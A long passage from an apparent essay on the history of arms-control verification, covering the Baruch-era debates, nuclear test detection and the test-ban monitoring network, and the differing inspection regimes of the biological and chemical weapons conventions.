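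Preventive war also lacked political support. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought a surprise attack contrary to the country's principles. Officials also saw no hurry. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and officials were so confident of their lead that many opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests, though the air force had one working in time to pick up the first test in 1949. Open discussion of preventive war grew only in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and an attack would have been more dangerous.

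Russell's argument also depended on a later war being certain. If the chance of such a war was one in ten, then for his argument to hold, it would have had to be more than ten times as destructive as the war he was prepared to risk. Given what hydrogen bombs can do, someone might accept that it would have been. But a threat would have given Stalin another reason to hurry, and bombing plants would not have removed the scientists' knowledge. To keep the Soviet Union from trying again, the United States would have had to occupy it or repeat the attacks.

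### As much disarmament as inspectors can check

By the early 1950s diplomats were looking for a compromise between control first and prohibition first. Jules Moch, a former defence minister who represented France in the disarmament talks, proposed the best-known one. He argued that neither control nor disarmament should happen without the other, and that governments should carry out, step by step, all the disarmament that they could control at the time. For example, if inspectors could count warships, governments should reduce their navies at once, even if nobody could yet find a hidden bomb.

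A British and French plan of June 1954 followed this approach. It linked the reduction and eventual prohibition of nuclear weapons to cuts in conventional forces and to the growth of a control body. Until then, states would regard themselves as forbidden to use nuclear weapons except in accordance with the UN Charter. The Soviet Union rejected the plan at first but announced on 30 September that it would accept it as a basis for a treaty, according to a chronology from the Eisenhower Library published by ICAAD.

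Moch's formula made agreement depend on what instruments could detect, and for nuclear weapons that was shrinking every year. If a country had produced 10,000 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors could check its records to within 2 per cent, it could hide 200 kilograms, enough for about thirty bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946, when the world's stock came from a few American plants, the same percentage error would have hidden far less. In May 1955 the Soviet government itself acknowledged that a state could conceal nuclear weapons from any inspectors then imaginable. A few months later the United States suspended its commitment to its earlier disarmament proposals. Moch's rule still allowed governments to limit armies, missiles or further production, but it ruled out the abolition of nuclear weapons that both sides had talked about since 1946, because inspectors could no longer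 verify it.

The delay had therefore made it harder to account for bomb material, which is one kind of control. Such accounting works best if it starts before much material exists. This is a good argument for setting up the monitoring early, even if the states concerned are not yet ready to disarm.

### Inspecting the weapons that remain

In September 1961 the two countries tried again to agree on principles for general disarmament. John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, negotiated for President Kennedy, and the deputy foreign minister Valerian Zorin negotiated for the Soviet Union. On 20 September they published a joint statement that required strict international control throughout disarmament, which seemed to settle the dispute over whether control or prohibition should come first.

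McCloy had wanted the statement to include another sentence, requiring inspectors to confirm both that a country had destroyed the weapons it promised to destroy and that the weapons it kept did not exceed the agreed level. Zorin would not sign a statement with that sentence, so McCloy left it out and recorded the American position in a letter. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union wanted control over disarmament but was resolutely opposed to control over armaments, which he regarded as legalized espionage.

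Both men had a serious point. Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to reduce them to 700. Inspectors watch it destroy 300, so they know it has 300 fewer, but they don't know how many remain. If it started with 1,400, it still has 1,100, and the other side may have disarmed on a false count. To find out, inspectors would have to search for missiles that the country says do not exist. That search would also give an enemy the locations of the 700 it is allowed to keep.

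The Soviet Union had a reason to avoid inspection in 1961. Its leaders had boasted of producing missiles in great numbers, but an American intelligence estimate dated 21 September, the day after McCloy and Zorin exchanged letters, put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at only 10 to 25. Inspectors would have revealed this weakness and shown the Americans where to aim.

The United States offered a compromise in 1962, based on an idea of the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons in each. The other side would then choose a few zones to inspect, and the number would grow as disarmament went on, which had the advantage of limiting each country's exposure while it was still heavily armed. If a country had ten zones and hid missiles in one, inspecting three at random would have a 30 per cent chance of including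 that zone, and seven zones would stay closed. But the first inspections would give limited assurance when the arsenals were largest, and a country with very few missiles would not want to open even three zones. The Soviet Union did not accept the idea.

### Why inspection can endanger the inspected

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed a general theory of this difficulty in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often do better by agreeing to keep the same relative strength with fewer weapons. They argue that the obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security.

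The condition is easy to write down. Let *a* be the least intrusive inspection that would reassure the other side, and *b* the most intrusive inspection that a state can accept without becoming dangerously vulnerable. An agreement is possible only if

*a* ≤ *b*.

Weapons that are easy to hide, or that look like civilian goods, raise the minimum level of inspection that one side needs to trust an agreement. A small arsenal kept in a few places lowers the maximum level that the other side will accept, because an enemy that learned the locations might destroy it all. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, changing the order of the steps does not help, since one of them will always involve an inspection that is either too weak for one side or too intrusive for the other.

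The theory fits 1946 closely. Baruch's survey would have given the United States the locations of Soviet uranium mines and plants, which its war planners lacked. An inspectorate meant to replace bombing as a means of enforcement could therefore have made bombing more practical. This explains why Stalin might have refused inspection even if he had wanted an agreement and believed that Baruch was sincere. He also had reasons that the theory does not cover: foreign inspectors travelling freely would have threatened his control at home, and he wanted the bomb for the standing it would bring.

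Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arming between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learned about the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and some of this information was useful to governments that wanted to remove him.

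If the theory is right, a state should accept more inspection once it can remain secure despite what inspectors see. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors visit its bases and stay outside the gate of a missile factory. By then it had thousands of warheads, many on submarines that no inspector of land bases could locate. But Mikhail Gorbachev was also far more willing than his predecessors to open the country, so this case is not enough to separate the effect of a secure arsenal from that of a different leader.

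Monitoring from outside a country's borders can also lower *a*. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos well enough for the superpowers to limit them by treaty. Neither side had to give the other any new access, though both agreed not to interfere with the satellites. The method works for objects as large as a silo, but it could not have found a few kilograms of plutonium or the laboratory where someone was working out how to use it.

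## Detecting nuclear tests before banning them

Nuclear test detection is an unusually clear case of monitoring built before it was needed. Like missile silos, nuclear tests can be monitored from outside a country's borders, because the explosions put radioactive debris into the wind or send waves through the ground. Governments could watch for tests without first agreeing on inspections, and the United States began doing so in 1947, when no other country had a bomb. In 1976, scientists from both Cold War blocs started designing a worldwide network to monitor a complete test ban, 18 years before the disarmament conference in Geneva began negotiating one in 1994.

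### The first Soviet test

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who headed the CIA's predecessor, asked General Groves what instruments could detect a foreign bomb test. Groves replied only at the end of December, saying that detection was practicable but needed development. But according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, experts thought detection was impossible. In June 1947 a committee reported in the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* that parts of a detection system could also trace radioactive clouds. That September Dwight Eisenhower, the army chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world.

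The air force practiced detection during American nuclear tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. Its aircraft caught bomb debris on filter paper, and weather observations showed that air from the Soviet Union drifted east across the Pacific, where patrols could reach it. An interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, about a year and a half after Eisenhower's order.

The programme had trouble getting money because intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953. Doyle Northrup, the detection office's technical director, and his colleague Rock later recalled in the CIA's classified journal that reviewers cut the first budget request by more than half, then halved it again. A committee under Robert Oppenheimer was willing to pay for collecting debris and studying how to tell explosions from earthquakes, but considered listening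 for sound waves too unpromising.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and one of its filters registered 85 radioactive counts per minute. The threshold for an alert was 50. It had been 100 until that summer, which this filter would not have reached, although the next filter from the same plane registered 153. The system had already raised 111 alerts, and Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, notes that all of them had natural causes such as earthquakes. After this alert, further flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples in two weeks. Chemists determined from these that the debris came from a plutonium bomb and was less than a month old.

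During this work, a panel reviewing the programme recommended ending its research phase and cutting its budget below what the programme had already committed. Officials approved the recommendation and ordered a spending freeze, which Northrup's superiors had to persuade them to reverse. The panel's advice was defensible at the time, since the network had raised 111 false alarms and the test was thought most likely in 1953. But a government that had timed the network for that date would have missed the test.

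President Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, so without the detection network Washington might have kept planning as if it still had a nuclear monopoly. But the network could not prevent the test, which broke no agreement. The samples also did not show how many bombs the Soviet Union had. The air force soon concluded that the Soviet Union could attack the American Northwest, but the country had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

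The network could not have deterred Stalin either, because he did not know it existed. Soviet officials learned from spies at the British embassy how the Americans had detected the test. The US Air Force did not admit until 1975 which of its units ran the system, according to the National Security Archive. Secrecy makes sense for intelligence, since a country that knows about the sensors may find ways around them. But a system meant to enforce a treaty has to be public, at least in outline, because potential violators must expect to be caught.

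### Telling explosions from earthquakes

If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, most of its debris stays there, so monitors depend on seismometers. The monitors have to detect an event and then determine whether it was an explosion or one of the many thousands of earthquakes that instruments record each year.

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. This mainly produces pressure waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. This produces stronger shear waves, which move the rock sideways, and stronger surface waves, which travel slowly along the Earth's surface. A source that sends out strong pressure waves but weak surface waves is therefore probably an explosion. Analysts also estimate the source's depth, because nobody can drill a test shaft much deeper than about ten kilometres.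 For small events, the surface waves may be too faint to measure, so analysts have to rely on the ratio of pressure to shear waves at nearby stations.

A seismic signal also gives a rough idea of the explosion's size. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists use the approximate formula

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in thousands of tons of TNT (kilotons). One kiloton gives a magnitude of about 4.5, and 150 kilotons about 6.1. In Nevada the rock deep below the test site absorbs more of the energy, and a commonly used formula is *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would therefore estimate well over 400 kilotons.

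In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Its estimates made too little allowance for the difference in rock. Later analysis found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to calibrate its instruments.

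The smallest detectable test depends on how quiet the ground is and how near the stations are. Grouping seismometers in an array and adding their signals can lower this limit, because the wave from a distant event reinforces itself while random noise partly cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of the number of instruments, so 25 instruments improve it about fivefold.

A cheating government can try to muffle its test. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would send out a much weaker signal, because the gas would press on the walls too gently to crack them. American scientists tested the idea in a Mississippi salt dome, where they exploded a bomb of about 5 kilotons in 1964 and a much smaller one two years later in the cavity left by the first. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.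 By the Kazakhstan formula, muffling a 5-kiloton test by that much would reduce its magnitude from 5.0 to 3.6. Roughly 1,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 5.0, and tens of thousands reach 3.6.

Muffling is difficult, though. A 5-kiloton test in salt needs a cavity about 86 metres across, and the diggers would have to dispose of more than 300,000 cubic metres of material without satellites noticing. Gas may also leak and reveal the test. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a political judgment. SIPRI pointed out in 1985 that total certainty is impossible, so governments have to decide how much evasion would matter militarily. A muffled test of a few hundred tons might help an experienced nuclear power check a design, but would be less useful to a beginner, who could not be sure in advance how large the explosion would be.

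### From the Geneva experts to the 1963 treaty

The Baruch Plan had failed amid a dispute over whether control or prohibition should come first. SIPRI's *Verification* contrasts that dispute with the more usual kind, over how much inspection is enough. The test-ban talks were mostly about how much inspection was enough, and they began with how to detect tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be verified. In seven weeks they agreed on a system of 160 to 170 land stations, about ten ships, and aircraft to sample the air. They expected it to identify most explosions down to 5 kilotons, leaving between 20 and 100 doubtful events a year that inspectors might have to visit.

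The Geneva experts' data on underground tests came almost entirely from one American explosion, of 1.7 kilotons, in 1957. When the United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, the signals were weaker than expected. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that the Geneva system would be only as effective for 20-kiloton explosions as the experts had expected it to be for 5-kiloton ones. Soviet negotiators saw this as an attempt to back out of an agreed report. Latter's work on muffling explosions, published the same year, suggested that the system was weaker still. The American findings were sound, and they show the danger of settling the details of a monitoring system on very little data.

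The United States responded with a large research programme, Vela Uniform, which funded test explosions, better analysis and a standardized network of about 120 seismic stations in some sixty countries. The stations were useful whether or not governments signed a treaty, and their records helped geologists establish that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

Negotiators argued about how many inspections each country should allow per year. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three and the United States wanted seven. For the Soviet leadership, even three meant letting foreigners into a closed country. If fifty doubtful events had occurred on Soviet territory each year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, one secret test would have had a 6 per cent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and a 14 per cent chance under the American one. For ten tests, the chance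 of at least one inspection would have been about 46 and 78 per cent respectively. In practice inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events and done better, but a single test would still have had a reasonable chance of escaping inspection under either quota.

The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. It did not provide for inspectors, because each side could already detect the forbidden tests from outside. According to a history published by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, the phrase "existing means of detection" entered the talks on an atmospheric ban in 1961.

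The ban thus covered the tests that instruments could detect, roughly as Moch had recommended. But governments also had another reason to leave out underground tests. Testing underground avoided most of the fallout that had caused a public outcry, while letting weapon designers continue their work. The nuclear powers went on to carry out well over a thousand underground tests. Seismologists steadily improved their methods, but apart from the 150-kiloton limit the ban did not widen for 33 years, which suggests that by the 1970s the main obstacle was governments' desire to keep testing.

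### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of seismologists and other specialists to work out how countries could share seismic data. Its members came from Eastern, Western and neutral countries. The group had no mandate to discuss whether a test ban was desirable, which made it easier for governments that opposed a ban to let the work continue.

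The group proposed a network of about fifty stations in 1978 and then tested its ideas three times. In the autumn of 1984, 37 countries exchanged summary measurements, such as wave arrival times, from 75 stations. In 1991 the participants exchanged full recordings, which let analysts examine doubtful events. This worked well enough to show that a smaller set of high-quality stations, many of them arrays, should do most of the detecting while others helped to locate events. A third test, with a prototype data centre near Washington, began in January 1995, a year after the treaty negotiations began.

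The negotiators could therefore adopt a seismic design that scientists had already tried out. They finished in August 1996, after about two and a half years. The 1958 experts had designed a whole system in seven weeks, and it lost credibility within months. The preparation shortened the build time but did not speed up the political decision, which came only with the end of the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1996 governments carried out several hundred more tests, and some could point to the scientists' work as evidence of good faith.

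Test detection was also unusually easy to prepare in advance, because operators could practice with the stations on daily earthquakes and on the nuclear explosions that governments were still setting off. The software in Bostrom's Panopticon, by contrast, would have to recognize weapons that nobody had ever made.

### A network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System is to have 337 facilities:

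| Technology | Planned facilities | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

More than 300 of the test-ban treaty's planned monitoring stations, about nine in ten, are now working. National governments host the stations, which send their data automatically to a centre in Vienna, and every state that has signed the treaty can receive all of it. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement while discussing how to monitor aerosols that might one day be sprayed into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Yahav and most of the co-authors work for a company that develops such aerosols, so they have an interest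 in showing that monitoring can come before agreement, but their account of the network is accurate in outline.

The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The first yielded less than one kiloton, and stations picked it up even though the network was far from complete. Seismic waves show that an explosion occurred but not whether it was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion would produce much the same signal. The proof is usually radioactive xenon gas, which a station in Canada detected about two weeks after the 2006 test and one in Japan detected nearly eight weeks after the 2013 test. No station found any after the 2009 test, probably because the tunnel stayed sealed.

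The treaty provides for inspectors to settle such doubts. If 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for leaking gas, disturbed ground and other traces. But they can do this only once the treaty is in force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By late 2026, thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty was still not in force. The inspectorate for chemical weapons, by contrast, began work as soon as its treaty took effect in 1997.

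The missing inspections might have helped settle a recent dispute. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary then said the planned tests involved no nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its tests to hide them, which China denied. The treaty organization said its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak for analysts to determine the cause.

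Both the accusation and the network's data could be correct. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, and much smaller ones in some regions. A 300-ton explosion muffled by a factor of 70 would shake the ground about as much as an unmuffled four-ton explosion, which is within the range of ordinary mining blasts. Inspectors who arrived within weeks might have found radioactive argon, but half of it decays every 35 days, so it would have disappeared long before 2026.

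### After detection

Iklé was writing mainly about a test ban when he warned that detection deters nobody unless a response follows. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he wrote that a violator might think it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might not respond to a single violation if doing so would risk long-term policies that seemed more important.

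The end of an informal testing moratorium soon gave Iklé's argument a rough test. The nuclear powers had stopped testing in late 1958, but on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed, and it exploded dozens of bombs that autumn, including the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready for a major atmospheric series until the following April. The Soviet resumption broke no treaty, and Washington had already declared itself free to resume, but the Soviet Union had gained months by preparing while the United States was unprepared. When Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the 1963 treaty, he promised to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly. That readiness was a form of enforcement capacity, though only of Iklé's restorative kind.

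Later cases mostly support him. After India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both, then lifted most of them in 2001 when it wanted their help after the September 11 attacks. The Security Council imposed sanctions after each North Korean test, but North Korea kept testing and now has perhaps fifty warheads. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored those sanctions. In the earlier formula, the network has raised *p*, the chance of detection, close to one for tests above a kiloton, but has done little to raise *q*, the chance that governments act. North Korea had not joined a test ban, so it did not violate one, but its signature would hardly have made the response more effective.

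Ambiguous evidence makes a response even less likely. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic of the kind a nuclear explosion produces. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a test, but many intelligence analysts believed it was. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, but nobody was punished. Iklé had said that evidence must impress the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it. The network in Vienna helps because no single government controls the data, but the treaty leaves each state to judge for itself what an event was.

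Still, detection has sometimes led to effective pressure. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed it, and joint pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the site. The discovery came before any test, and both superpowers wanted the same outcome. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) found more varied results in four undisputed violations of other arms control agreements, including an illegal radar and a North Korean weapons programme. American satellites found the best-known illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later, after its policy towards the West had changed.

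No country except North Korea is known to have conducted a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. Fear of detection may have contributed to this, but the established nuclear powers also gave up relatively little by not testing, because they already had data from hundreds of tests.

### If hiding improves faster than finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, consider a different danger, that new technology could make it easier to build a bomb in secret. AI might replace some of the experts a country needs, and 3D printing might produce parts it would otherwise have to buy abroad. Detection would improve too, through better satellites and software. But companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, while governments have usually upgraded detection in steps after a crisis. For example, nuclear inspectors received wider powers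 only after Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991. The early work on test detection is an exception.

Their model gives each side a score. Concealment, *P*, starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection, *D*, starts at 50 and rises in jumps. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(*κ*(*P* − *D*))),

where *κ* sets how sharply the odds change as one side pulls ahead. The chance never falls below 10 per cent, and it is 55 per cent when the scores are equal. States are assumed to start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, as if ten technically advanced countries each had a 0.5 per cent annual chance of trying. Adding up λ(1 − *p*) over ten years, where λ is that rate, gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

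Allison and Herzog compare two modest detection upgrades, worth 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, with a "moonshot" of three larger ones, worth 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6. The moonshot also raises *κ* from 0.4 to 0.6. The last column, derived from their equations, shows when concealment overtakes detection.

| Concealment doubles every | Undetected attempts, modest upgrades | With moonshot | Reduction | Concealment overtakes detection |
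|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 | 98% | Year 6.3, delayed to 10.3 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 49% | Year 4.4, delayed to 7.2 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 2.5% | Year 1.1, delayed to 1.4 |

If AI progress is very fast, the extra spending therefore gains only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then get more from export controls, limits on access to AI models, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when concealment is improving quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large.

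The result depends heavily on the scores they chose. Even the moonshot raises detection only to 82, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment always overtakes detection eventually. In the slowest case this happens a few months after the ten-year period ends, so the 98 per cent reduction depends partly on where they stop counting. They describe the model as a way to organize thinking, not a forecast. Nobody has measured concealment and detection on a common scale, and a chatbot's gains on science tests may do little to help a country obtain plutonium.

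Spending helps more in a second version of the model, in which more states attempt a bomb once concealment is far ahead of detection. With the fastest AI progress, the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 1.44, and the moonshot cuts it by more than a third, to 0.90. Even with the moonshot, the chance of at least one undetected attempt would still be 59 per cent.

The model covers secret weapons programmes in general, and tests may become a smaller part of them. Allison and Herzog note that better simulations can help a country avoid tests that others might observe. Even now, a simple bomb may not need a test. The United States dropped an untested design on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs of a similar type without a full test. More compact and powerful weapons have usually required testing, so the network still makes it harder to develop an advanced arsenal in secret.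 But it might record nothing from a country that wants only a few crude bombs.

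## Biological weapons banned without inspectors, chemical weapons with them

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but no comparable signal reveals a secret fermenter or chemical reactor. Monitoring biological and chemical weapons therefore depends much more on giving inspectors access to sites. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, banned the weapons but did not provide for verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, had trained inspectors ready when it took effect in 1997.

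Both bans came long after the weapons were developed. German troops released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, 82 years before the chemical treaty's inspectors started work, and Japan spread plague among Chinese civilians during the Second World War. The two cases can therefore be used to compare having enforcement ready when a ban takes effect with trying to add it afterwards, but they cannot show what would have happened if inspectors had existed before the weapons did.

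### A ban on weapons that few generals wanted

Diplomats in Geneva had long discussed chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. British diplomats said openly that nobody could verify such a ban in the usual sense, since a laboratory growing bacteria for a weapon looks much like one growing them for a vaccine. They thought the risk acceptable because no army relied on germs, whereas several wanted to keep chemical weapons to retaliate in kind.

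President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because the United States had already given up biological weapons, it lost little by signing an unverified ban. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and negotiators finished the text about six months later.

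The negotiators abandoned a British proposal for the UN Secretary-General to investigate suspected attacks. A member that suspects a violation can only consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No member made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

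In the earlier deterrence formula, a small penalty is enough if *G*, the gain from cheating, is close to zero. The negotiators in effect assumed that *G* was small for everyone, but most of their evidence was about what Western generals wanted.

The treaty bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose, without listing them. Members may make or keep one only if they have a peaceful purpose for it and the type and quantity fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, calls this the general purpose criterion and points out that it covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. It solves the problem Soviet officials had in 1975, when they wanted to ban new weapons but could not name any. But an inspector needs to learn much more to judge the purpose of an activity than to look for a listed substance.

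### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership saw much more to gain. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded it that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and Soviet officials apparently doubted that the Americans had stopped their own programme. Soon after signing the treaty, the government created Biopreparat, which secretly developed weapons while making vaccines and medicines. By common estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

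The best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a weapon, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a longstanding opponent of biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible after talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, and they established that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. They published this finding in 1994.

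By then insiders had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the long concealment on the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on members' self-reporting.

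It is less certain whether inspectors would have found the programme sooner. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites under a private arrangement with Moscow. They saw far more production capacity than seemed necessary for vaccines. At one site they noticed dents in a steel test chamber that looked like blast damage, and their hosts said workmen had made them with hammers. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for. The hosts admitted nothing, and Russia has never opened its main military biological sites to foreign experts.

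### Adding verification afterwards

After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a way to check compliance. A group of government experts known as VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to permanently stationed inspectors. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would require states to declare relevant sites, accept occasional visits and submit to an investigation if others suspected a violation.

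In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes could make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would seldom catch a cheat and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Supporters thought even imperfect visits would make a large secret programme harder to run. In September the *New York Times* reported that a US defence agency had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment sold on the open market, and had made harmless bacteria there to see whether anyone could do this unnoticed. The experiment supported the American claim that such plants are hard to find, but it also gave other countries a reason to want to examine American defensive research.

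Adopting the ban first had weakened the supporters' position. Since it was already in force, a government that disliked inspections could refuse them and still keep whatever protection the ban gave. If the ban and the inspections had been part of a single agreement, refusing inspections would have meant giving up that protection too.

Members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up another working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects in the group's mandate, including verification, peaceful cooperation and help for victims of an attack. Every member has to accept the result. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says delegates began the August 2026 session by refusing to confirm wording they had already accepted in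 private. By the end of that month they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text.

That figure overstates how close members are to agreement. Agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and in August members still disagreed about trade restrictions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification, and in February it wanted future talks to focus on the treaty's first two articles, which contain the main ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others want verification to cover the promise of peaceful cooperation too. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has five working days left, from 7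 to 11 December 2026.

Even a successful report would not create inspectors. On verification, members agree mainly that their next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss it. If that group has to report to the following review conference, a decision would come in 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, such a system could compare members' annual reports with scientific papers, budgets and purchases, and flag anything odd for a human analyst. However, the reports are voluntary. In 2025, 113 of the nearly 190 members filed one, and 74 of those kept theirs restricted.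 That left 39 public reports, so software that relied on public information would mostly examine the countries with the least to hide.

### An inspectorate ready on the first day

The negotiators of the chemical treaty allowed time to build the inspectorate by letting the treaty take effect only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. A preparatory commission started work in The Hague in February 1993, writing manuals, choosing equipment and recruiting staff. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify in October 1996, and the commission trained the first inspectors over the following months. The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, and inspections began that June.

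The commission did this without knowing whether the United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, would take part. The United States ratified the treaty four days before it took effect, and Russia about six months after. If both had stayed out, the inspectorate would have had very little to inspect. Governments accepted that risk, and as a result they did not have to negotiate about inspectors after the ban was in force.

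Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) start from what each member declares. Members must report any chemical weapons they have, any factories that have made them since 1946, and civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists. The first list contains weapons such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as research. The second contains weapons ingredients with modest commercial uses. The third contains chemicals like phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which industry now uses in large amounts to make plastics.

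Routine inspections compare these declarations with what is on the site. At a weapons depot, inspectors count and seal munitions and watch their destruction. At a civilian plant, they check records and equipment and may take samples. In a normal year they visit about 240 of nearly 5,000 industrial sites, concentrating on the riskier plants. If they chose at random, each plant would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years. A visit can still miss something, and routine inspectors do not go to sites that a government has not declared.

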